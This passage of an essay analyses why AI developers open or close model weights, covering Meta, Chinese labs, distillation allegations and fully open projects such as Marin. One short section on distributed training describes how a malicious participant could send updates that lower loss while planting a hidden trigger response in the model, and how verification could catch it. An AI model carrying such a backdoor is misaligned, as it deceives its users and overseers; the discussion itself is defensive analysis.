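A rival can't charge much for a model if people can get a similar one for nothing. Customers still pay for the computing that runs the free model, but many cloud companies can provide that, and competition among them keeps the price down. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites two studies that found open-weight models selling for 70 to 90% less than closed models of equal ability. Cheap AI does little harm to a company that earns its money from advertising, but it takes away income that OpenAI and Anthropic would otherwise spend on their next models.

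The company may also own a business that benefits when people use open-weight models. Alibaba lets people download most of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud service. It also designs AI chips and aims to have 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, whoever made them. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion in September 2026 for Hugging Face, the site that hosts more than three million models.

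Giving away weights can also lead other developers to build on a company's model. As they learn how it behaves and write tools for it, the company's next version becomes easier for them to adopt. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a South Korean think tank that counted 1,845 models published by South Korean accounts between January and August 2026. Chinese models were the basis for 49.3% of them, up from 1.2% in 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 864. The count doesn't show how many people used these models or whether Alibaba earned anything from them.

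Foreign customers have reason to prefer Chinese weights to a closed Chinese service because, if they run the model on their own machines, they don't have to send their data to China and the developer can't cut them off. This doesn't remove every worry about dependence, since South Korea is still paying for its own models.

Open weights help with recruiting too. Bostrom noted that talented researchers want to show what they can do, and releasing a model that anyone can test lets them do that. DeepSeek was little known outside China until it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025.

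The main drawback is that a cloud company can host the weights and keep the customers, and the developer may get nothing. Redis and Elastic had a similar problem with their software. This may be one reason open models account for a much smaller share of revenue than of usage.

### A model of fees and openness

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, work out how open a developer should be when it sells access to a model and expects a competitor to arrive. Their game has two periods and three players. The incumbent developer has the only model in period one. The deployer, a business such as the maker of a coding assistant, adapts the model for its own users. The entrant, a second developer, offers a rival model in period two.

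The incumbent begins by choosing a high or a low fee and a level of openness, η. Openness here includes the weights, documentation, tools and licence terms, or anything else that makes the model easier to adapt. The deployer then decides how good to make its application. Reaching quality Q costs it

cQ²/(1 + η),

where c is a constant. A more open model is cheaper to adapt, so the deployer makes a better application, people use it more, and the incumbent collects more in fees.

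In period two the deployer can stay or switch. Whatever the incumbent published also helps the deployer to adapt the entrant's model, and divides the cost of doing so by 1 + η. The deployer's experience from period one helps only if it stays, and divides the cost of adapting the incumbent's model by 1 + kQ₁. Here Q₁ is the quality it reached in period one, and k measures how much its experience is worth. Both developers charge the low fee in period two and open their models fully, because the game then ends and neither has a later competitor to fear. The deployer therefore stays if, and only if,

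kQ₁ ≥ η.

The incumbent therefore has three sensible strategies. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens its model fully and lets the deployer leave. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but publishes little enough to keep the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, which encourages so much use that it can publish more and still keep the deployer.

In one example, Xu and colleagues set the fees at 2.5 and 0.5, c at 1, maximum openness at 1.5, and the deployer's revenue at 5 per unit of use. The incumbent's total profit is then as follows.

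| k | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

Openness falls sharply and then recovers as experience becomes more valuable. If a deployer can easily change models, the incumbent may as well be open and charge what it can now, much like a follower in a race. The incumbent has the most reason to hold back when doing so is just enough to keep the customer.

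Forcing the incumbent to be fully open can therefore backfire. When k is 0.25, full openness would make the entrant's model so attractive that the incumbent could no longer keep the deployer. The incumbent would raise its first fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and the quality of the deployer's application in period one would fall from 5.1 to 3.1. Quality in period two would rise from 12.9 to 14.1, since the entrant's model would be easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss to society outweighs the later gain. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience is also useful with the entrant's model.

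The game assumes that the deployer has to buy access from the developer. A permissive licence lets other companies host the weights, so the high fee in Harvest would be hard to sustain unless the licence restricted hosting. The game also treats the two models' abilities as fixed, so nobody can win by finding a better training method first. It therefore explains competition for customers among similar models, but is much less useful for understanding a race to strong AI.

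### Meta opens, closes and opens again

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of Llama, its first well-known language model, only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had leaked them, and Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down. That July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which excluded only Meta's largest competitors.

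Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave his reasons for releasing Llama in an open letter in July 2024. He wrote that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, so the release would not undercut its revenue. Apple's rules for phones had limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor for AI as well. Meta had also saved billions of dollars by publishing its data centre designs, because other companies adopted them and suppliers began to make the equipment as standard. He expected AI to stay so competitive that Meta would not lose much of an advantage by giving away any one model.

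The first of these reasons would no longer apply if a company began to sell access to its models, and neither would the last if it expected a large lead. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The same day, he told investors that the models were becoming too big for most people to run, and wondered whether sharing them would mainly help competitors.

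Llama 4 disappointed users, and Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes Meta's change of strategy to this. Meta formed an expensive new research group, which released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include "new open source models".

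Keeping a model closed let Meta collect users' prompts and the model's answers as training data, which it doesn't receive when people run downloaded weights on their own computers. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes a cheaper version of the service for customers who allowed Meta to train future models on this data. They paid $0.20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, about a twentieth of the normal price.

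In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on a single graphics card. According to Hugging Face (2026), Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model and released it under the permissive Apache licence. In an essay published alongside it, Zuckerberg argued that concentrating AI in a few hands was itself dangerous. He still wanted the United States to restrict exports to China of the scarce advanced chips needed to train models, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*.

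Meta then released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model in August. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release on 15 October. The model has 816 billion weights and runs on two powerful desktop computers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes tools for training it further. Meta's own licence lets "many developers" use it for free, which implies that others must pay or ask permission.

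By then it was no longer Meta's best model. Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced two stronger models without open weights. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave the better one a score of 56, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reports that Meta offered the better model only to subscribers of its coding product and sold access to the other at the same price as Opus 5.5.

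Meta now sells access to models, so the first argument in Zuckerberg's 2024 letter has lost much of its force. KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* suggests that subscriptions could become lucrative for Meta. In 2026 the company acted much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, releasing a model's weights just as it replaced that model with a better one. But Meta's open model was much stronger than OpenAI's, and Meta released the weights only a few months after launching the model.

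### The Chinese developers

Four Chinese developers account for many of the best-known open-weight models.

| Developer | Weights it has released | What it has withheld or delayed | Main ways of earning money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 and models in the V4 series | Training data, much of the training code | Access fees; a hedge fund pays for research |
| Alibaba | Most Qwen models | Training data; the weights of Qwen4-Max | Online retail, cloud services |
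| Moonshot | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Training data; some hacking ability, removed before release | Access fees, subscriptions |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5.3 and earlier models | Training data; newer models reportedly late | Installing models for customers, access fees |

DeepSeek has published unusually detailed papers about its methods. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, so DeepSeek has not needed quick profits as a company with outside investors might. It can still make money by running its own models efficiently. In early 2025 it calculated that a day's use at its listed prices would bring in more than six times the cost of renting the chips, but said its actual income was far lower because much of the use was free or discounted.

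In August 2026 DeepSeek's models overtook Google's in requests on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models, after Google had been first for 51 weeks. Two weeks later DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level. Mozilla calls this the first rise in the list price of an open model. A closed developer could have raised its prices further, but DeepSeek's customers can take the same weights to a cheaper host.

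Moonshot, a start-up, released Kimi K3 in 2026. Its licence for an earlier model, K2, was nearly unrestricted but required very large commercial users to display the name "Kimi K2" in their products. This gave Moonshot publicity from companies that might otherwise have used its work without paying or crediting the firm. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro, its next model after K3.

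Zhipu has earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines. Open weights suit this business because a bank or government office can try the model before paying Zhipu to adapt and maintain it. Before opening GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Zhipu reviewed its security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems, much as programmers do under an embargo. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware), citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu's later models are behind schedule because it has lost access to some rented chips.

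Alibaba has moved furthest towards closed models. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without releasing the weights. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* notes that there was no technical report either. Alibaba promised smaller open versions, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that it released one of them 18 days later. That model has 35 billion weights, about 1.5% as many as Qwen4-Max.

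Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed when it launched the model in November. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with the company's earlier flagships. Business Standard counted the previous one, Qwen3.8-Max, among the open-weight models. But Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, so it was returning to an old policy.

Alibaba's motive in November is hard to establish. The company earns more when customers have to use its cloud service, and Qwen4-Max was the most capable Qwen model so far. But the Chinese government had just proposed restricting exports of AI that could attack important networks, and Alibaba was tightening its security. As with OpenAI, commercial and safety motives would both lead to the same decision.

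### How far open models lag behind

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. According to Mozilla's September 2026 edition, Epoch put the best open models about eight points, or about four months, behind the best closed ones on average. Mozilla reached a similar figure, 4.4 months, from tests by METR, another research organisation. METR measures the length of task a model can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need for it. Over 4.4 months, the length that closed models could manage grew by a factor of 1.74.

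Mozilla also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends had continued, open models would have caught up in about eleven months. Later evidence suggests that the gap is not closing. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Epoch had found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and estimated that it could reach nine months as Chinese laboratories lost access to chips and found distillation harder.

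On Artificial Analysis's index, the best open model also trailed the best closed one, by three points on 1 September and by eighteen in November. The two figures aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in between. But Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, also finds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently scored below American ones in evaluations over the past year.

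Results on individual tests vary a good deal around the average. Kimi K3 debuted first in a popular ranking for web-page design, and on a test of command-line work it scored 88.3, against 88.8 for one of OpenAI's models. On professional tasks it was 92 rating points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%. Mozilla warns that the models' developers ran most of the tests in its comparison.

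All these figures compare models that the public can use. A closed developer may have a stronger model for months before launching it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Its lead over the makers of open models could therefore be much longer than four months.

### Do followers open and leaders close?

The models of research races suggest that a follower gains more by publishing than a leader does. On 1 September 2026 the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open. In the sample used in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, which covers 23 open and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025, the open models were also generally further behind the best model of the day.

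That paper was mainly about how investors react. The economist Daniel Björkegren measured how interest rates on long-term US government bonds changed from fifteen trading days before each release to fifteen days after. They fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. The model's capability, its distance from the frontier and, among open models, whether the developer was Chinese made no meaningful difference.

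*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* therefore gives some reason to think investors expect openness itself to affect the economy. They might expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or to lead more companies to borrow to invest in AI. The result rests on only 47 releases, many of them close together, and assumes that developers didn't choose release dates for reasons connected with the bond market. In some tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend. Share prices of American AI companies may have done worse around open releases, as one would expect if free models hurt their business, but the figures varied too much to be sure.

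Neither pattern shows that a company opens a model because it is behind. Meta is a useful test because its position and policy both changed. It opened Llama while it was behind and closed Muse Wonder once it was near the front, as the theory predicts. But it also closed Muse Spark while it was still behind. *Life After Llama* describes that model as weaker than its rivals at coding and at carrying out tasks independently. Perhaps Meta expected to catch up soon, or wanted the income and the data.

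Alibaba is also hard to classify. In its own tests, Qwen4-Max was better at coding than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Alibaba could consider itself a leader among Chinese developers, but it was a follower compared with Anthropic. Whether its decision fits the theory depends on which competitors Alibaba cared about.

Companies with leading models have also released them. In 2018 Google released the code and weights of BERT, a language model that had beaten every other on the standard tests. Customers weren't paying Google directly for BERT at the time, and Google could use it to improve its search engine even if others had copies. More recently, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, although the model led in web-page design and beat closed rivals on several other tests. Some closed models still ranked above it overall, so Moonshot may have gained more from the attention than it lost by sharing the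 model's strengths.

Whether a company is ahead is therefore only a rough guide to whether it will give away its weights. How much it could earn by being the only one with the model seems to matter more. A follower usually can't charge much, because customers can buy something better, but a leader can when the technology is valuable. BERT came before companies could sell language models for much, while Muse Spark came from a company that was about to start selling them. If this is right, the makers of open models are likely to close them as they get closer to strong AI, unless they earn much more from a complementary asset.

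### Distillation

Distillation lets a company learn from a rival that publishes nothing. Its engineers send the rival's model many questions and train their own model to give similar answers. They don't get the rival's weights, but they may get much of the model's skill for far less than it cost to develop. Makers of open models can therefore free-ride on closed laboratories, just as closed laboratories free-ride when they use open papers and weights without giving anything back.

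Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had done this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which together exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's answers and does not offer Claude in China.

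Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in early 2025. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model might include text written by OpenAI's models.

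Others doubted that the copying mattered as much as Anthropic implied. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains and writes about open models, thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make much difference. The number of messages also doesn't show what a company did with the answers, since its engineers might have used Claude for ordinary programming or to compare it with their own models. Outsiders couldn't check the accusation properly because Anthropic had the account records.

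The larger totals are harder to dismiss. If an average answer was 2,000 tokens long and cost $20 per million tokens, the price of Muse Wonder and Claude Opus 5.5, all 16 million answers would have cost about $640,000, and DeepSeek's share about $6,000. Even ten times as much would be very little compared with the cost of developing a leading model. But a company still needs a good model of its own, enough chips, and people who know which questions to ask, so distillation can't explain everything these companies have achieved.

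If distillation works, a leading developer gains less by keeping its weights secret, because selling access lets rivals copy some of its model's abilities. It can respond by hiding the model's reasoning, watching for suspicious accounts, or restricting who may use its best models. Each of these measures also makes a closed model harder for honest outsiders to study. Anthropic strengthened its defences again in October 2026.

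In his August essay, Zuckerberg defended distillation and complained that American laboratories faced more restrictions on training data than foreign ones. This position suited Meta, which was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI and might have gained from distilling their models. Meta's own closed models have since reached the frontier, so it now has more to lose if others distill them.

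### How far these releases are from open development

People outside these companies have built many models from the released weights. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, and Xu and colleagues cite Hugging Face's count of more than 150,000 on its site. Most derivatives adapt a finished model to a language, a subject or a smaller machine. Their makers rarely have a way to contribute to the next Qwen, and they see it only when Alibaba decides to publish it.

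Unlike the kernel's programmers, the developers of open-weight models usually work in private for months and then release a model, sometimes with a paper that explains part of the method. DeepSeek's papers have helped other laboratories, but DeepSeek chooses what to put in them and when to publish.

The right to fork is also less useful for models with open weights than for ordinary free software. The companies that forked Terraform started with the complete source code. A group that wanted to continue Qwen without Alibaba could train the published weights further, but to build a successor as good as Alibaba's, it would have to assemble new data, work out the unpublished parts of the method and find enough chips, all without Alibaba's private experience. Users who chose Qwen because it was open have no comparable way to continue the series if Alibaba keeps closing its best models.

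## AI models built in the open by communities and public institutions

A few projects publish their training data, their full training code and a record of how they chose their methods, all of which Meta and Alibaba withhold. Anyone who disagrees with one of these projects can build on its work independently, but they still need to obtain the chips to do so.

### EleutherAI and BLOOM

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online chat group whose members wanted to build an open counterpart to GPT-3. Volunteers assembled and published the Pile, 825 gigabytes of text for training language models. They couldn't pay for the computing, so Google lent them the chips for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided those for GPT-NeoX-20B, which the group released in February 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B had about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3.

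More than a thousand researchers took part in BigScience, a collaboration that Hugging Face organised in 2021 and 2022. Their model, BLOOM, had 176 billion weights, about as many as GPT-3. They trained it for about three and a half months on 384 graphics chips in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The computing was worth an estimated three million euros. Anyone could download BLOOM, but its licence forbade certain harmful uses, so it wasn't free software.

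### OLMo, Marin and Apertus in 2026

Three of the best-known fully open projects now have paid staff. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, makes the OLMo models. Marin began at Stanford University in 2024 and moved a year later to Open Athena, a non-profit that tries to give universities access to frontier AI. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, make Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS.

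| | OLMo | Marin | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is public during the work | Mainly the training software; most of the rest comes with each release | Proposals, code, data choices, live results and failures | Most material comes with each release |
| Who decides | Ai2's staff | Open Athena's staff, after public discussion | Staff of the three institutions and a steering committee |
| Who pays | A foundation that Allen planned, the US National Science Foundation, Nvidia | Open Athena's backers; donors of computing | Swiss public institutions |
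| Main language model | OLMo 3, 32 billion weights | Snowball, 67 billion; a model with 535 billion is in progress | Apertus 1.5, 70 billion |

Marin comes closest to open development. It started training its largest model in August 2026. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) says the team documented the design, the data and the predicted result on GitHub during the run. Anyone could watch the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, fall from day to day. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the run the largest open and live training run in history.

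Marin also publishes forecasts before its large runs, which makes it harder for a developer to claim it understood a result that came from luck. Percy Liang, one of Marin's founders, describes one such forecast in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026). The team predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion weights, and the result was within 1% of the forecast.

All three projects are well behind the leading companies. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The best open-weight models are well behind the closed leaders on that index, and other evidence suggests that the public projects are even further behind.

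The most detailed comparison is for Marin's Snowball. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball's average rank among similar models, on tests Marin chose, was 8.13, compared with 8.93 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. A lower rank is better, but a gap of less than 4.14 could be chance, so in October 2026 Marin had roughly matched a model that OpenAI had released for free fourteen months earlier. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size.

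Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo, wrote in *Farewell Ai2* (Interconnects) that the OLMo models were obviously far from the frontier, even for their size. The Swiss model Apertus has passed four million downloads, but some users called its first version "unusable", according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Ibrahim reports that version 1.5, which added image input and step-by-step reasoning, narrowed the gap with its rivals but was still weak on key tasks.

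### One Marin experiment from proposal to result

Marin records each experiment as a GitHub issue, a public page where outsiders can comment. Issue 1295 covered the plan to scale up Marin's first model from 8 billion weights to 32 billion. The team trained the larger model in the summer of 2025, first on spare Google chips that it could lose at any moment, then on a reserved machine. Only one person kept the run going on most days, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

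According to Marin's account of the run, the loss kept jumping, far more often than with the smaller model. Some outsiders who saw the public charts said the run was doomed, while others thought the jumps looked acceptable. The team limited how far a single training step could change the weights. Luca Soldaini, then on the OLMo team, suggested skipping unusually large changes, as OLMo's software did. These measures made the jumps smaller but didn't stop them.

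After 80,000 steps the jumps became unavoidable. The team tried restoring the training software's record of earlier changes, which helped for a few thousand steps, and then tried a different training algorithm, which failed. It then added QK-Norm, keeping the weights from step 80,000, and the jumps disappeared. QK-Norm rescales the numbers a model uses to decide which earlier words are relevant, and researchers at Ai2 and Google DeepMind had already reported that it helped. In a public report on the repair, Marin admitted that it had been "too proud, too foolish to try" QK-Norm earlier, because its other trial runs had been stable without it.

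The last stage of training also went wrong. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The team found that questions from the test had accidentally got into the training data in an unusual format. The model had learned that format, so it did badly on the normal one. The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the last stage with cleaner, more thoroughly shuffled data. The final model averaged 65.2 over nineteen tests, compared with 63.2 for OLMo 2 and 68.1 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, both of about the same size.

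A finished paper might have mentioned QK-Norm and left out the rest. Strevens complained that scientists withhold this kind of detail, which could save another team weeks of expensive failures. Marin also commits to publishing an experiment before it knows how valuable the result will be. If an experiment went surprisingly well, rivals could see the result as soon as Marin did, so Marin could not hide it without visibly changing its practice. But Marin could still run an experiment elsewhere and never open an issue for it.

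### Why a volunteer cannot easily supply a training run

Training an AI model is much harder to divide up than work on Linux, where a maintainer can test a volunteer's fix without rebuilding the rest of the kernel from scratch. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the chips normally have to share their results before any of them can continue.

The start-up Arcee AI trained an open-weight model with about 400 billion weights on 2,048 Nvidia chips in 33 days. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* puts the cost at roughly $20 million. The model wouldn't fit on one of those chips, and if it did, the chip would need 185 years to do the same work.

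Even a fully open model is hard to fork, because only people with enough computing power can continue its training. When Marin's run failed at step 80,000, an outsider who disagreed with the team's repair could have tried a different one on a copy, but only with a machine large enough to continue the run.

The supply of chips also affects what the staff can try. Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that Marin received 768 Nvidia GB200s in July and had to produce a model by December. That left about 25 days to prepare, 80 to train and 15 to spare. Marin therefore favoured designs close to those that had worked in its earlier runs. Training finished on 5 November, but the model still needs post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

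Outsiders can contribute by running small experiments. In one that Dial describes, raising one setting by a fifth made the training unstable, so Marin changed the design. That test took less than a hundred-thousandth of the final run's computation, by a common rule of thumb that counts six operations per active weight for each token of text. A university group could run many such tests. Their results don't always carry over to larger models, though, as Marin found when its 32-billion-weight model became unstable.

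Outsiders were slow to contribute despite this opportunity. Feuer says Snowball was the first Marin model to receive substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena. Two of these researchers came from the University of California, Berkeley, and one from the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany. They worked on post-training, which usually needs much less computing than the initial training. One improved the model's use of a computer's command line, another taught it to correct its mistakes, and the third worked on the training software and a version specialised in programming.

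Outsiders also build on finished models. At Hack Apertus, a series of programming events running from October 2026 to May 2027, teams make applications that others can reuse. Like the people who adapt Qwen, the teams get a useful model but have little say in how its makers train the next one.

### Training on machines with many owners

Some groups have tried to train models without one large cluster by connecting machines over the internet, but the amount of data the machines must exchange makes this difficult. A model with 72 billion weights takes up about 144 gigabytes, which takes 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Ordinary training would require an exchange of about that size after every step.

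In distributed training, each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends the others a summary of how its weights have changed. The others add these changes to the shared model, and everyone continues training from the result. Participants can shrink the summary by sending only the largest changes and rounding them.

Suppose twenty participants train for 20 minutes at a time and compress their summaries a hundredfold. Each needs about 12 seconds to send its own summary and just under four minutes to receive the others', so it spends roughly 15% of its time waiting. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights across three continents and reported that its machines were busy 83 to 96% of the time. It trained a later and much larger model, INTELLECT-3, on 512 chips in one cluster.

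The largest such run up to March 2026 produced Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) says that more than 70 independent participants trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* counts about twenty participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, presumably because it includes only those working at any one time. By the same rule of thumb, the run used about a fifth as much computing as Marin's largest.

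Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* gives a score of 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. According to Import AI, people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. Anyone could join the training without permission, but they needed at least eight B200 chips, which cost several hundred thousand dollars. That ruled out nearly everyone who could contribute to Linux from a laptop.

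### How contributors are checked and paid

A project that lets strangers change its weights has to expect some bad changes. The Covenant run used a program called Gauntlet to score each participant's changes and choose which ones to add to the shared model. TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* says that Gauntlet rewarded participants for reducing the loss and for taking part reliably. Participants received tokens from Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own digital currency.

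Measuring the loss works well against lazy participants, because someone who trains nothing can't easily send changes that improve the model. It works less well against someone like Jia Tan, who did good work on xz to plant a back door. Such a participant might send changes that lower the loss but also teach the model a hidden response to some rare phrase. Gensyn's fixed order of calculation would help, because a checker could repeat any suspicious training exactly.

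Paying contributors solves part of the free-riding problem. A participant in the Covenant run earned something for contributing its chips, even if everyone else could download the finished model. But the money ultimately comes from people who buy Bittensor's currency, so the pay depends on their confidence. On 10 April 2026 Covenant AI, the company that had organised the run, left Bittensor in a dispute over how the network was governed. According to Own Your Mind, the currency lost about 15% of its value. Later that month, BlockEden.xyz reported that the network was planning to train a trillion-weight model without the company.

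### Models that nobody can download

Another way to pay contributors is to sell access to the model and share the income. Pluralis Research, a start-up, has proposed dividing the weights among the participants so that nobody ever holds the whole model, to stop cloud companies from hosting their own copies. A user's question would pass through each participant's part in turn, and the participants would split the fee.

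Someone could try to collect all the parts by joining repeatedly under different names. The participants can make this harder by changing their parts in ways that cancel out. In a simple case, one participant holds a table of numbers A, the next holds B, and together they turn an input x into BAx. They choose a random table M that has an inverse, and replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹. The answer doesn't change, because

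BM⁻¹MAx = BAx.

A thief who copied the first part yesterday and the second part today would have BM⁻¹A, which gives the wrong answers. But the defence fails if all the holders decide to combine their parts.

Such a model would also be slow. If each word had to pass through twenty machines and each transfer took 50 milliseconds, a 500-word answer would take more than eight minutes. The network could serve many users at once, but each would still wait that long.

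The programs that run the network could be free software, but the model would not be. Neither users nor participants could run it on their own machines, study all its weights or pass on a copy. A group that wanted to fork the model would need cooperation from the holders of every part, so opening it would be about as hard as making Linux proprietary.

The arrangement addresses one of Hibbard's worries, because no owner could use the model alone to get ahead of everyone else. It also gives participants a reason to pay for training. But the model is still closed, and its many owners would have the same commercial reasons as OpenAI to keep it closed.

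### Who leaves, who pays and what the projects are for

The biggest loss of staff has been at Ai2. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* reports that at least ten people moved to Microsoft, including the former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and the core of the OLMo group. Soldaini, who had helped Marin with its unstable run, was one of them. Their earlier work is still public, but Marin can't expect similar advice from them now, because Microsoft may want to keep its methods private.

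Goertzel expected staff who changed jobs to carry secrets out of closed laboratories. Researchers who left Ai2 for Microsoft took their experience with them, and Ai2's openness may have made them easier to recruit, because publishing also shows researchers' abilities to companies that pay more. When Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced the first of these hires, he praised Farhadi for leading Ai2 in releasing more than a hundred models in a year, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*.

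Money was probably one reason for the departures, though the individuals may have had others. When Ai2 announced Farhadi's departure, its board chair, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He questioned whether charitable money was best spent on trying to keep up with technology companies. People familiar with Ai2 also told GeekWire that a change in funding had contributed. The institute's main backer, a $3.1 billion foundation, had stopped providing an overall annual budget and was considering separate proposals instead. Lambert didn't join a closed laboratory when he left, but wrote that he had come very close to moving to industry.

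Ai2 continues to work on open models. It has a share of a $152 million computing project that the National Science Foundation and Nvidia support, and in October 2026 it released new software for training large models. Marin has grown from one full-time employee to ten and has received donated computing from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. Nvidia profits when more laboratories can train models, so its support for Ai2 could last even if openness never makes money for the laboratories. However, they would depend on a company whose interests might change.

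These projects can be worth funding even if none of them produces the best model. Dial explains that Marin aims to approach the frontier, so a somewhat weaker model would still be valuable, whereas a company that wants to be its customers' first choice gains little from coming close. EPFL's *Apertus* describes the Swiss model as a blueprint and a way to build expertise, and CSCS (2026) presents it as a model the country can control itself, unlike commercial alternatives. Lambert sees OLMo as a tool for other researchers, since graduate students can change one part of a published method and see what happens. Ai2's *OMAI compute now live* adds that closed companies spend much of their computing on experiments whose results they never publish.

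These aims fit the conditions under which Heesen expects selfish scientists to share, because the projects earn credit for each result and don't expect to win a final prize. But if one of Marin's experiments produced a method that greatly sped up AI research, a company with fifty times as many chips could adopt it the same day and publish nothing in return.

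## Arrangements that could keep competing developers sharing

Copyleft would not stop a company from taking Marin's best method and publishing nothing in return, because copyright covers code but not methods. Marin could forbid a company to distribute a closed version of its training software, but the company's engineers could still read how a method works and write their own program. A patent might stop them, though Marin would have to apply for one in many countries, often before publishing, and then find out who was using the method in private.

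### Copyleft for models

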